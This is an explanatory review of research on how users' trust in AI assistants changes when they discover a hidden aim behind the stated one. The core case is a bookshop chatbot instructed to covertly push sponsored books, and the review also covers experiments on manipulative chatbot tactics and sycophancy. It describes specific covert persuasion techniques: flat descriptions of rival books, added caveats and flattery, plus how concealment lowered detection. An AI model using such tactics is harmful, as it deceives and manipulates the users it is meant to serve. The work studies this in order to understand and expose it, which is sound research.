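# Does trust in AI systems fall when users discover a gap between stated and actual intent?

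## Stated intent, actual intent and the measurement of trust

Psychologists, engineers and philosophers all study trust in AI systems. Most of the older work measures how much less people trust a system, such as an autopilot or a robot, after it makes an error. Newer work examines systems that companies describe as serving the user, some of which also serve somebody else, such as an advertiser. Researchers reveal this to users and record changes in trust and use. Most of the direct experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and they often find that people's stated trust falls further than their use of the system does.

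An online bookshop might present its chatbot as help in finding the book that suits the customer best, but give the language model behind it a standing instruction to steer customers toward sponsored titles. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built a working assistant of this kind for an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*.

The *stated intent* is what a system, its developer or the firm that deploys it says the system is for, in this case finding the best book. The *actual intent* is what people have trained, instructed or designed the system to do, in this case selling sponsored titles. If the two conflict and nobody tells the user, the actual intent is a *hidden aim*. An openly announced sponsorship deal is not a hidden aim, and neither is an unannounced instruction to keep answers short, because it does not conflict with what the shop has promised.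 Researchers call it *intent disclosure* when a firm tells users what the system is trying to achieve and on whose behalf. *Identity disclosure* only tells users that they are dealing with an AI system, so a chatbot labelled "AI assistant" can still have a hidden aim. Participants in experiments usually learn of the aim at the *debriefing*, when the researchers explain at the end what they had concealed.

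A gap between stated and actual intent can come from the model's training, the developer's aims or the deployer's instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, illustrates a gap from training with a medical assistant trained on data from a Reddit forum where lay people discuss their illnesses. Its advice may sound convincing but be unsafe, even though nobody intended or hid the gap. The study's example of a gap from the developer's aims is an assistant that books holidays. The user sees it as a trusted friend who knows her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her.

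The bookshop's gap comes from the deployer. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that one company may develop a model that another turns into a product. The company that trained the bookshop's model may have no interest in which novels sell. If the customer finds out about the sponsored titles, she may blame the chatbot, the shop or the maker of the model, and she cannot tell from the conversation which of them is responsible.

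### Whether a machine can have an intent

Actual intent, as defined above, is a fact about training, instructions or design. It does not require a mind, and someone with access to the shop's instruction could check it by reading it. Some philosophers nonetheless object to speaking of trust in machines at all. Their argument, as Gabriel and colleagues set it out, is that relying on something means predicting its behaviour from its past performance, whereas trusting somebody means expecting them to act out of goodwill or to honour a commitment, which makes betrayal possible. They argue that machines have neither goodwill nor commitments, so people can only rely on them, and to call this trust is a category error. *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, by Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, defends a strong form of this view and calls the prevailing talk of trust in AI fundamentally misplaced.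 Even Manzini and colleagues, who keep the word "trust", doubt that assistants have intentions and accept that an AI system cannot truly betray anyone.

In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) concede that automation lacks intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions because people design it for a purpose. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, illustrate this with security robots that patrol car parks. Someone who feels watched may come to distrust the robot, its developers and the firm that deploys it because of the robot's purpose rather than its performance.

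Another reply is that people attribute motives to machines, and Lee and See expected them to do so more as machines took on human features such as speech. The standard definition of trust, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), allows for this. Although written for colleagues at work, it applies to any identifiable party whom the trusting person *perceives* to act with volition, whether or not that perception is correct.

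Manzini and colleagues add that "mere reliance" also describes modern AI badly. Reliance in the philosophers' sense presupposes regular, predictable behaviour, and AI systems are often too opaque and variable for that. Others have looked for a kind of trust that needs no inner motives. *Caveat usor* (2023) treats trust as a cluster of attitudes. Some of these require a trustee with motives, but the habit of no longer questioning whether a thing is doing its job does not. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, model trust in AI on trust in institutions. On their account, a trustworthy system is competent, responds to the morally relevant facts of its setting, and comes with public evidence of both.

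These replies do not all defend the same claim. Because users attribute motives to a chatbot, it makes sense to ask whether their trust falls, but this does not show that they are right to feel betrayed. In the bookshop case they probably are, since a person wrote the instruction, although the feeling should be directed at the shop. The case of the medical assistant trained on forum posts is harder. Nobody intended the bad advice, so there is no intention for the patient to resent, but she has at least as good a reason to stop following it.

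### Trust, reliance and the grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. For AI systems, *trust* is the willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to serve one's goals. Trust therefore requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict what he will do, but they will not risk telling him anything. A chatbot that pushes sponsored books in every conversation is just as predictable, and a customer who knows this has little reason to rely on its recommendations.

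*Reliance* is the behaviour of following a system's advice or continuing to use it. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, then intentions, then actions. They treat trust as an attitude, one step earlier than the "willingness" of Mayer and colleagues, because other things intervene between an attitude and an action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Mayer and colleagues also note that people cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative or when some outside control protects them, so a drop in trust can leave behaviour unchanged.

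Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed reasons why one party trusts another to three. *Ability* is the skill to do the task, and it is specific to a domain, so a firm may trust a good analyst with its data but not with its most important client. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* means that the trusted party keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether actions match words.

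These grounds can vary separately, which matters when an aim is hidden. The bookshop's chatbot may show its ability by describing every novel in the catalogue very well, while the sponsorship counts against its benevolence. The mismatch between what the shop promised and what it instructed the model to do counts against integrity, even if the customer ends up with a book she loves. Mayer and colleagues also proposed, without testing it, that integrity weighs most early in a relationship, before people have learned much about the other party's benevolence. If they are right, integrity should weigh heavily for most participants in experiments, who have known the chatbot for only a few minutes.

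Lee and See adapted the three grounds for trust to automation. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For AI assistants, Gabriel and colleagues distinguish *competence trust*, the user's trust that the assistant has the capabilities it needs, from *alignment trust*, the user's trust that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments toward her, so that the technology fits her interests and values. Manzini and colleagues develop the same analysis in a conference paper and state that alignment covers both benevolence and integrity.

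| The user's question | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Gabriel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the task? | Ability | Performance | Competence trust |
| Does it keep to acceptable principles? | Integrity | Process | Alignment trust |
| Does it serve my interests? | Benevolence | Purpose | Alignment trust |

Process and integrity match only loosely, because a user may understand an algorithm completely and still reject the principle it follows. Kox and colleagues report a dispute about whether the terms "benevolence" and "integrity" suit robots at all, given doubts about machine intent. They keep both terms because robots are gaining more authority to make decisions, and because people can find a robot trustworthy in one respect but not in another.

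Lee and See review an experiment in which operators read a written description of what the automation was for and began with high trust in its purpose. A stated intent can thus create trust before the user has seen the system do anything. Lee and See also argue that trust suffers when the grounds for it contradict one another, and they cite research in which trust was particularly damaged when managers' actions did not match the intentions they had conveyed. Whether this evidence from offices carries over to chatbots is an empirical question.

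A *trust violation* is an event that falls short of what the trusting person expected. *Trust repair* is a later apology, explanation, denial or promise meant to restore trust.

### How researchers measure trust

The commonest instrument is a rating scale. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, present the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which they designed for robots but which also works for trust between people. Participants rate how well sixteen words or phrases describe the agent. The full list, in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, has four groups:

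- Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent
- Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous
- Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic
- Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity

The reliable and capable groups make up what Ullman and Malle call capacity trust, and the sincere and ethical groups make up moral trust. A customer who has just learned about the sponsored titles might rate the chatbot lower on "candid" but not on "competent". A single question about overall trust would not show this difference. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested whether the groups change separately by giving 798 people scenarios in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse on one of the four dimensions. They report evidence that the components can be told apart.

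The sixteen-item version has no group of items for benevolence, the ground for trust that a sponsored recommendation most obviously threatens. A second version adds one, but according to its entry in the HRI Scale Database, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust - version 2* (2024), the paper that introduced it reports no test of reliability or validity, and much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation. Scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable, since two scales for trust in automation have proved only weakly related.

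Advice-taking measures reliance. The participant gives an answer, sees the system's advice and answers again. For numerical questions researchers often compute the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, sees an estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 minutes toward the estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people switch to the system's answer.

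Choices with money at stake also measure behaviour, and they make insincere answers costly. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or take one dollar instead, and offered the choice again after the debriefing. The amount has to be chosen carefully. In a pilot with two dollars, almost everyone took the cash, so the measure could hardly have detected a difference. Such a choice also measures trust only indirectly, because a reader who has lost all trust in the chatbot may still want the book.

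Researchers often compare results from different scales using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores around their average). Suppose that customers who don't know about the sponsorship rate their trust at 5.0 on average on a seven-point scale, those who do rate it at 4.4, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.2. Then d = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' ratings overlap considerably. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of the uninformed customers trust the chatbot less than the average informed customer.

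None of these measures shows whether a person trusts a system the right amount. *Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads people to accept wrong advice (*overreliance*), and too little leads them to reject correct advice (*underreliance*).

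## How far a discovered gap should change trust: a model with numbers

A customer who discovers that the bookshop has kept something from her should usually trust its chatbot less. How much less depends on what she believed beforehand and on how often honest shops do the same thing. A small probability model shows how to calculate the change. The bookshop numbers below are hypothetical.

### Updating the odds

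Suppose a shop's chatbot is either *aligned*, serving only the shop's stated intent, or *misaligned*, also serving a hidden aim. The customer cannot tell which, so she assigns a probability to its being aligned. In this model, "trust" means that probability. It corresponds to benevolence and integrity, and ability comes in later, when she decides whether to follow the chatbot's advice.

*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) has a more general version, in which a person assigns probabilities to many possible models of how an AI agent works. Her trust depends on how likely she thinks the agent is to fulfil a "contract", roughly what she expects of it. Trust is appropriate when her estimate matches the true likelihood, which is a formal statement of trust calibration.

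Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each observation:

new odds of alignment = old odds × (chance of the observation if aligned ÷ chance of the observation if misaligned)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the customer starts 90% sure that the chatbot is aligned, which is odds of 9 to 1. The chatbot then gets a publication date wrong. If aligned chatbots make this kind of error in 10% of conversations and misaligned ones in 15%, the error is 1.5 times as likely from a misaligned one. The odds fall to 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 to 1, and her trust falls to about 86%.

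Now suppose that instead of the error she finds a leaked instruction for the chatbot never to mention the shop's arrangements with publishers. An honest shop might write this to keep a contract confidential. If 1% of aligned chatbots and 50% of misaligned ones have such an instruction, a misaligned chatbot is 50 times as likely to have one. The odds that hers is aligned fall to 9 to 50, and her trust falls to about 15%.

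The result depends heavily on the figure of 50. If the instruction were only ten times as likely from a misaligned system, her trust would fall to 47%. If every shop routinely wrote such instructions, finding one would not change her trust. A user who has never seen how companies instruct their chatbots has little basis for choosing the number, so two reasonable people could react very differently to the same leak.

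Small pieces of evidence also add up. Five independent errors like the publication-date one would lower her estimate from 90% to about 54%. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports experiments in which as few as five confident but wrong predictions caused a loss of trust that lasted through later interactions. Those participants had reason to doubt the system's ability rather than its motives, but the evidence accumulates in the same way.

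People may update less than Bayes' rule requires. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as they should have (a coefficient of 0.52, over 3,430 updates). A bookshop customer who updated this way would end at about 51% after finding the instruction, instead of 15%. But the participants were learning from ordinary successes and failures, and people may react more strongly to a concealed instruction.

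### Whether to keep following the advice

Trust of 15% does not yet settle what the customer should do. She also needs to know how good the advice is from each type of system, and how well she would choose without it. Suppose that on her own she picks a book she likes 60% of the time, and that an aligned chatbot picks one 90% of the time. If a misaligned chatbot manages only 50%, then after the discovery following the advice succeeds

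0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 50% ≈ 56%

of the time. This is worse than her own 60%, so she should stop.

But a misaligned system may steer only some choices. Suppose it pushes a sponsored title in one conversation out of five, is right half the time in those conversations, and otherwise performs as well as an aligned one. It is then right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. Following it after the discovery succeeds about 83% of the time, so she should keep following it even though she now thinks it is probably misaligned.

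| Choices that a misaligned system steers | How often it is right | Success from following the advice, before discovery | Success from following the advice, after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 86% | 56% |
| Half | 70% | 88% | 73% |
| One in five | 82% | 89% | 83% |

Trust falls from 90% to 15% in every row, but she should stop only in the top row. This may be one reason why, in experiments that expose a chatbot's aims, trust ratings fall more than people's intention to rely on the system.

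A system that is wrong half the time could still have 90% of her trust, because she can't recognise every bad recommendation. A mediocre sponsored novel looks much like an honest misjudgement of her taste, and the ratio of 1.5 used above covers only the slips she can spot. If she could spot them all, the system would soon lose that trust.

Whether a customer should keep following the chatbot depends heavily on how well she chooses without it. A well-read customer who chooses correctly 85% of the time on her own should follow it before the discovery, when she can expect it to be right 89% of the time, and stop afterwards, when she can expect only 83%. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. With one choice in five steered, a customer who is right 60% of the time on her own should stop if a steered mistake harms her more than about 3.7 times as much as an ordinary one. So large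 a difference is unlikely for novels but could easily occur with a loan or a medicine.

A customer may also carry on because she updates too little. If she takes only half the correct step, she ends up at 51%, and in the top row of the table she would then expect the advice to succeed about 70% of the time. She would keep following a system that she ought to drop. Her behavior would look the same as that of a customer who carries on for good reasons, so continued use does not by itself show that a user has weighed the evidence well.

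### Listeners who already expect bias

So far the customer has started out mostly believing the shop, but economists have also studied what happens when she doesn't. A claim such as "we find the best book for you" is *cheap talk*, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as communication that the listener cannot verify and in which lying does not directly harm the speaker. In verifiable disclosure, by contrast, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

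The classic model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects both of them. The paper showed that when the sender's and receiver's interests differ somewhat, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose the shop knows how well a book suits the customer on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and wants her to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is. Exact scores would not be credible, because she would subtract the exaggeration and the shop would then exaggerate more. The shop can still credibly send one of two vague messages, "below 30" or "above 30", which lead her to estimate 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the true score is exactly 30, the shop would like her to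 believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the messages. At any other score, it prefers the true message. If the shop wanted to add 25 points or more, no informative message would be credible.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes describe the two extremes. A sender who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything. When their interests are directly opposed, messages are no more informative than "babbling", and the listener should ignore them.

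In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias from the start, so she loses information but isn't deceived and has no gap to discover. Real customers fall somewhere between this sceptic and the customer who believes the shop. A customer who assumes that most shops push something might start at 20% trust. The leaked instruction divides her odds by the same factor of 50, but her trust falls only to about 0.5%, a loss of less than 20 percentage points, compared with about 75 for the believer. If a misaligned chatbot is right only half the time, the discovery doesn't change her behaviour either, because following the chatbot would have succeeded 58% of the time and she was already ignoring it.

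Listeners can apply the same discount to an AI system's statements about its own confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who does not know whether an AI reports its confidence honestly or strategically. The more the user expects a strategic system to inflate its confidence, the less a confident report does for her trust. An admission of doubt has the opposite effect. Suppose that an honest system always admits low confidence on a hard task, while a strategic one inflates its confidence with probability x. If the user's belief that the system is honest was h, then after such an admission it becomes

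h ÷ (h + (1 − h)(1 − x))

With h at 0.9 and x at 0.8, her belief rises from 90% to about 98%. This increase gives a strategic system a reason to admit doubt occasionally, which would lower x and make such admissions less reassuring.

### Why trust returns more slowly than it falls

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, studied distrust of those who manage risks such as nuclear power. He introduced the *asymmetry principle*, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research on nuclear energy, bad events affected people's reported trust much more than good events did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food.

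Bayes' rule produces an asymmetry by itself, so psychologists need not assume a bias to explain all of it. To climb from 15% back to 90%, the bookshop customer needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 50. A good recommendation is weak evidence, because a system that steers one choice in five still makes good recommendations 82% of the time, compared with 90% for an aligned system. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.1, so she would need more than 40 in a row to reverse the effect of one leaked instruction. If the system passed an independent audit that passes 98% of aligned systems and 2% of misaligned ones, that single result would restore almost as much trust.

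A customer's initial trust also affects how far news can move her rating. At 90%, she can gain at most 10 points but lose up to 90, so bad news will move her rating further even if it is no stronger as evidence. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply, found evidence that both initial trust and whether the news was good or bad mattered. A convincing test for bias would compare good and bad news that are equally strong as evidence, but ratings of news events don't measure that strength.

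### Betrayal aversion

The model also assumes that a bad recommendation hurts equally whether it comes from bad luck or a hidden aim. Research on *betrayal aversion* suggests that a hidden aim hurts more. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) defines betrayal aversion as a strong dislike for violations of trust norms.

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff began this line of work in 2003 by asking people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, nearly doubling their risk of death to avoid being killed by a device meant to protect them. People who were asked only to compare a 2% risk with a 1.01% risk chose the smaller one, so confusion about the arithmetic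 does not explain the result. An airbag has no intentions, so this result is the most relevant one for readers who doubt that people can feel betrayed by a machine. In *Safety First* (2011), Koehler and Gershoff found that the effect depended on how the choice was presented, and that it weakened when the product harmed people by failing to act or when participants chose for someone else.

*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) measured the aversion with money. A player could take a certain $10 or gamble on getting either $15 or $8. In the trust game, another person decided the outcome and earned $22 by betraying the player or $15 by being fair. In a comparison game with the same payoffs for both people, chance decided. Players stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would gamble. If the true probability was at least that high, the gamble went ahead. Otherwise,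 they received $10.

Someone interested only in average winnings would ask for at least a (10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8), or about 0.29, chance of getting the $15. Players asked for 0.32 on average when chance decided and 0.54 when a person did. By the same formula, 0.54 fits a player for whom betrayal feels like receiving about $4.10 instead of $8, and 0.32 fits one for whom bad luck feels like receiving about $7.60. Relative to the $15 they had hoped for, betrayal hurts about one and a half times as much as bad luck. If this carried over to the bookshop, that ratio would fall well short of the 3.7 needed to make the customer stop when the chatbot steers one choice in five.

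The size of the effect is uncertain. Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider other explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* found that people state lower minimums when they face worse prospects, so differing expectations could account for part of the gap. When Aimone and colleagues had the same 56 students play both games, the average difference was only 4 percentage points, compared with 22 in the earlier study. Of those students, 45% demanded better odds from a person than from chance, but 32% accepted worse odds from a person. However, *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found the effect in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* held the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether investors might learn that a person had betrayed them. The possibility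 of finding out cut investment by about a third. Betrayal aversion therefore looks real on average, but many individuals do not have it.

Kormylo (2023), in *A Jagged Little Pill*, tested whether betrayal aversion extends to algorithms. In an investment game with real money, 275 online participants could make their own decision in each round or hand it to an adviser. The adviser was either a human they had met on a video call or an algorithm, and both used the same formula. After ten rounds, some participants read a warning that the adviser's incentives conflicted with theirs and that it would occasionally over-invest. Participants used the human adviser in 45% of rounds without the warning and 29% with it. They used the algorithm in 41% of rounds without the warning and 46% with it, which shows no sign of betrayal aversion overall, although use of the algorithm seemed to dip in the early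 rounds. Those warned about the human earned about a fifth less because they turned down good advice. A second experiment with 123 students found the same pattern, and the journal version, *Till Tech Do Us Part*, has the same conclusion.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the bookshop, and it favours the plain model without a betrayal cost. Two differences limit how far the result applies to the bookshop. The participants received an open warning, so nobody caught the adviser hiding anything. The algorithm also appeared as a graphic, whereas a chatbot holds a conversation and may seem more like the man on the video call.

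### Predictions

The plain model makes several predictions that experiments could contradict:

1. Discovering a concealed instruction lowers trust more than an ordinary error that does the same damage. Equal falls would suggest that people respond to the harm and ignore what it reveals about intent. Experiments that compare error with intention test this directly.
2. People who trusted the system most beforehand lose the most percentage points, at least when the discovery is strong evidence. If those who already expected bias fell just as far, they would be reacting to something other than new information.
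3. Reliance falls most among people who have a good alternative. If experts and novices kept using a compromised system at the same rate, habit would be a better explanation than the calculation above.
4. Reliance falls mainly on the choices that the hidden aim affects, provided that users know which ones these are. A customer who learns about sponsored novels should still ask the chatbot for opening hours.
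5. A credible audit restores more trust than a short run of good answers. If neither helped, people would be treating the discovery as final, which Bayes' rule does not allow for anyone who began with some doubt.
6. People abandon a self-interested system no sooner than one that makes equally frequent and equally costly random errors. Betrayal aversion predicts that they abandon it sooner, even when its advice is still better than their own judgement.

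## Whether users notice a hidden aim

The predictions above concern users who have discovered a gap. In experiments that hide an aim from users, most do not discover it on their own.

The early evidence came from advertising. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant that asked shoppers about their preferences and steered them toward one product without their awareness. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour. In some groups, the chatbot worked brand names that fit the conversation into its answers. Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of the people who received these ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant felt that the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". People who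 received unlabelled ads rated the chatbot's answers as more credible and helpful than people who received no ads did.

Other participants saw a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an ad. About half of them said they had not noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. This group trusted the chatbot less than the others did. When Tang and colleagues later asked about advertising in the questionnaire, people in every group described ads inside chatbot answers as intrusive and worried about manipulation. But they were judging the general idea, and the researchers did not ask them to rate the same chatbot again.

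### Secretly sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues, who built the bookshop chatbot, measured what people chose, what they noticed and how they reacted to the truth. They recruited 2,012 American e-book readers and let each choose one book to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. Software marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Because the marking was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest, and participants who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

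The researchers ran two experiments in January and February 2026, both preregistered, meaning that they had filed their predictions and analysis plans in advance. Together these compared five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** a chatbot with an instruction to talk customers into sponsored books.
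- **Labelled persuasion:** the same chatbot, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- **Concealed persuasion:** a chatbot with an instruction to persuade customers without letting them notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of model made no significant difference.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
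|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect by itself on the share of customers who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled it. The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, although fuller disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but customers still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have if choosing at random.

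After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering, and those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. With concealment, 14.6% reported bias and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. Most participants therefore failed to detect the steering because they suspected nothing, though those who did suspect something could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

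Some of that suspicion was probably unrelated to what the chatbot did. Judging by the scores for the search page, about 12% of its users also reported bias, and they named sponsored books little better than chance. The score for labelled persuasion may instead understate how many people noticed it, averaging only 35.1% even though all of these participants had received a warning. Some may have seen the labels but not thought of openly labelled promotion as "bias". Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot was arguing.

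The chatbot's methods help explain why so few customers noticed. It praised sponsored books lavishly and wrote an average of 67 more words about each of them than about the others. But the techniques that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats about the competing books and describing them in a flat sentence or two. (The models picked their own techniques in each conversation, so this is a correlation.) A customer who reads a flat description cannot see the livelier one the model would have written if the book had been sponsored. Outright false claims were also rare. Under the instruction to conceal, the models mostly stopped giving competing books flat descriptions, and the average difference in length shrank to 29 words.

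### What changed after the debriefing

Before the debriefing, 30% to 39% of participants in each version kept their book instead of taking a dollar, with no significant differences between versions. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than people who had used the search page. The researchers then explained the promotion, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. Most people stood by their decisions, as the researchers had predicted, but the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions.

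Five points is a larger change than it seems, because only about a third of participants had kept a book and could still give it up. Roughly one in seven of them did. If only people with sponsored books changed their minds, and they had kept their books as often as everyone else, then with the persuading chatbot, nearly one in four people who had kept a sponsored book gave it up.

The measure is still little evidence of trust in the chatbot, since the customer learned more from the debriefing about the chatbot's aim than about the novel's quality. Asking whether she would use the chatbot to choose her next book would have come closer to measuring reliance, but the experiment had only one shopping session. Its survey measured satisfaction and confidence in the chosen book, neither of which measures trust.

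The debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which may also have encouraged participants to reject their books. This is a real possibility because participants in the labelled condition gave up their books at the same rate, even though they had known about the promotion from the start. Salvi and colleagues think these participants simply learned more from the debriefing than from the labels.

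They also suggest, on thin evidence, that trust built through conversation may be unusually fragile, because it fell significantly in every chat condition but not with search. The difference between the neutral chatbot and the search page was only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The falls of 5 points came from chatbots that also promoted books much harder than the search page did, so conversation itself may not be the cause.

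### Visible tactics that users do not report

Perhaps the bookshop's customers missed the aim because they had no reason to look for one. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) gave its 150 participants a reason to look, and a button to flag any message they found manipulative. The participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten points fixed in advance, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or claiming to remember the smell of bread. At one point it described a hotel warmly and a rival in a single plain sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings.

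Four in five participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Two of the five groups had read definitions of the tactics just before starting, but the typical participant in those groups also flagged nothing. The tactics were not especially subtle. Two of the researchers read a sample of messages without knowing which were scripted to be manipulative, and each recognised a tactic in 45 of the 51 that were.

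People who don't flag a message may still have noticed something wrong, since someone busy planning a holiday may not bother to click. Another result supports this reading. When an animated dog barked at suspect messages and showed a warning that users could dismiss, participants accepted 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% without any warning, but they did not flag significantly more messages. A study that counts only reports may therefore miss some of the resistance.

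Participants flagged flattery in 4% of cases, less often than any other tactic, and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with it. The acceptance rate is weak evidence that flattery works, because the script added a compliment to a suggestion that many people might have accepted anyway. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), who read conversations that each contained a manipulative tactic, also often overlooked flattery, politeness and wordiness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour.

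### Flattery raises trust

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate their actions even when this is unwarranted. It can raise users' trust as long as they don't recognise it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

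Participants whose AI took their side thought themselves more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with the second version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. In the live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot's ratings were 8% higher than the other chatbot's for competence and reliability, and 9% higher for morality, which covered truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. Participants were also more inclined to use the sycophantic chatbot again. In written comments, they called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the chatbot that disagreed with them.

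The other chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" rather than respond neutrally. Part of the difference in trust may therefore arise because people dislike being condemned.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps separate the two explanations. In the study, 200 people each discussed political questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had no added instructions, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Participants rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, against 4.26 for the version without instructions. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. In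 a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions. The objective version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 9% for the strongly sycophantic version.

However, the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the version without instructions, which already agreed with users a great deal. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. It also included no questions about morality, so the evidence for higher moral ratings comes only from Cheng and colleagues. Naveed and Fain also cannot tell whether people objected to the objective version's disagreement or to the tone in which it disagreed.

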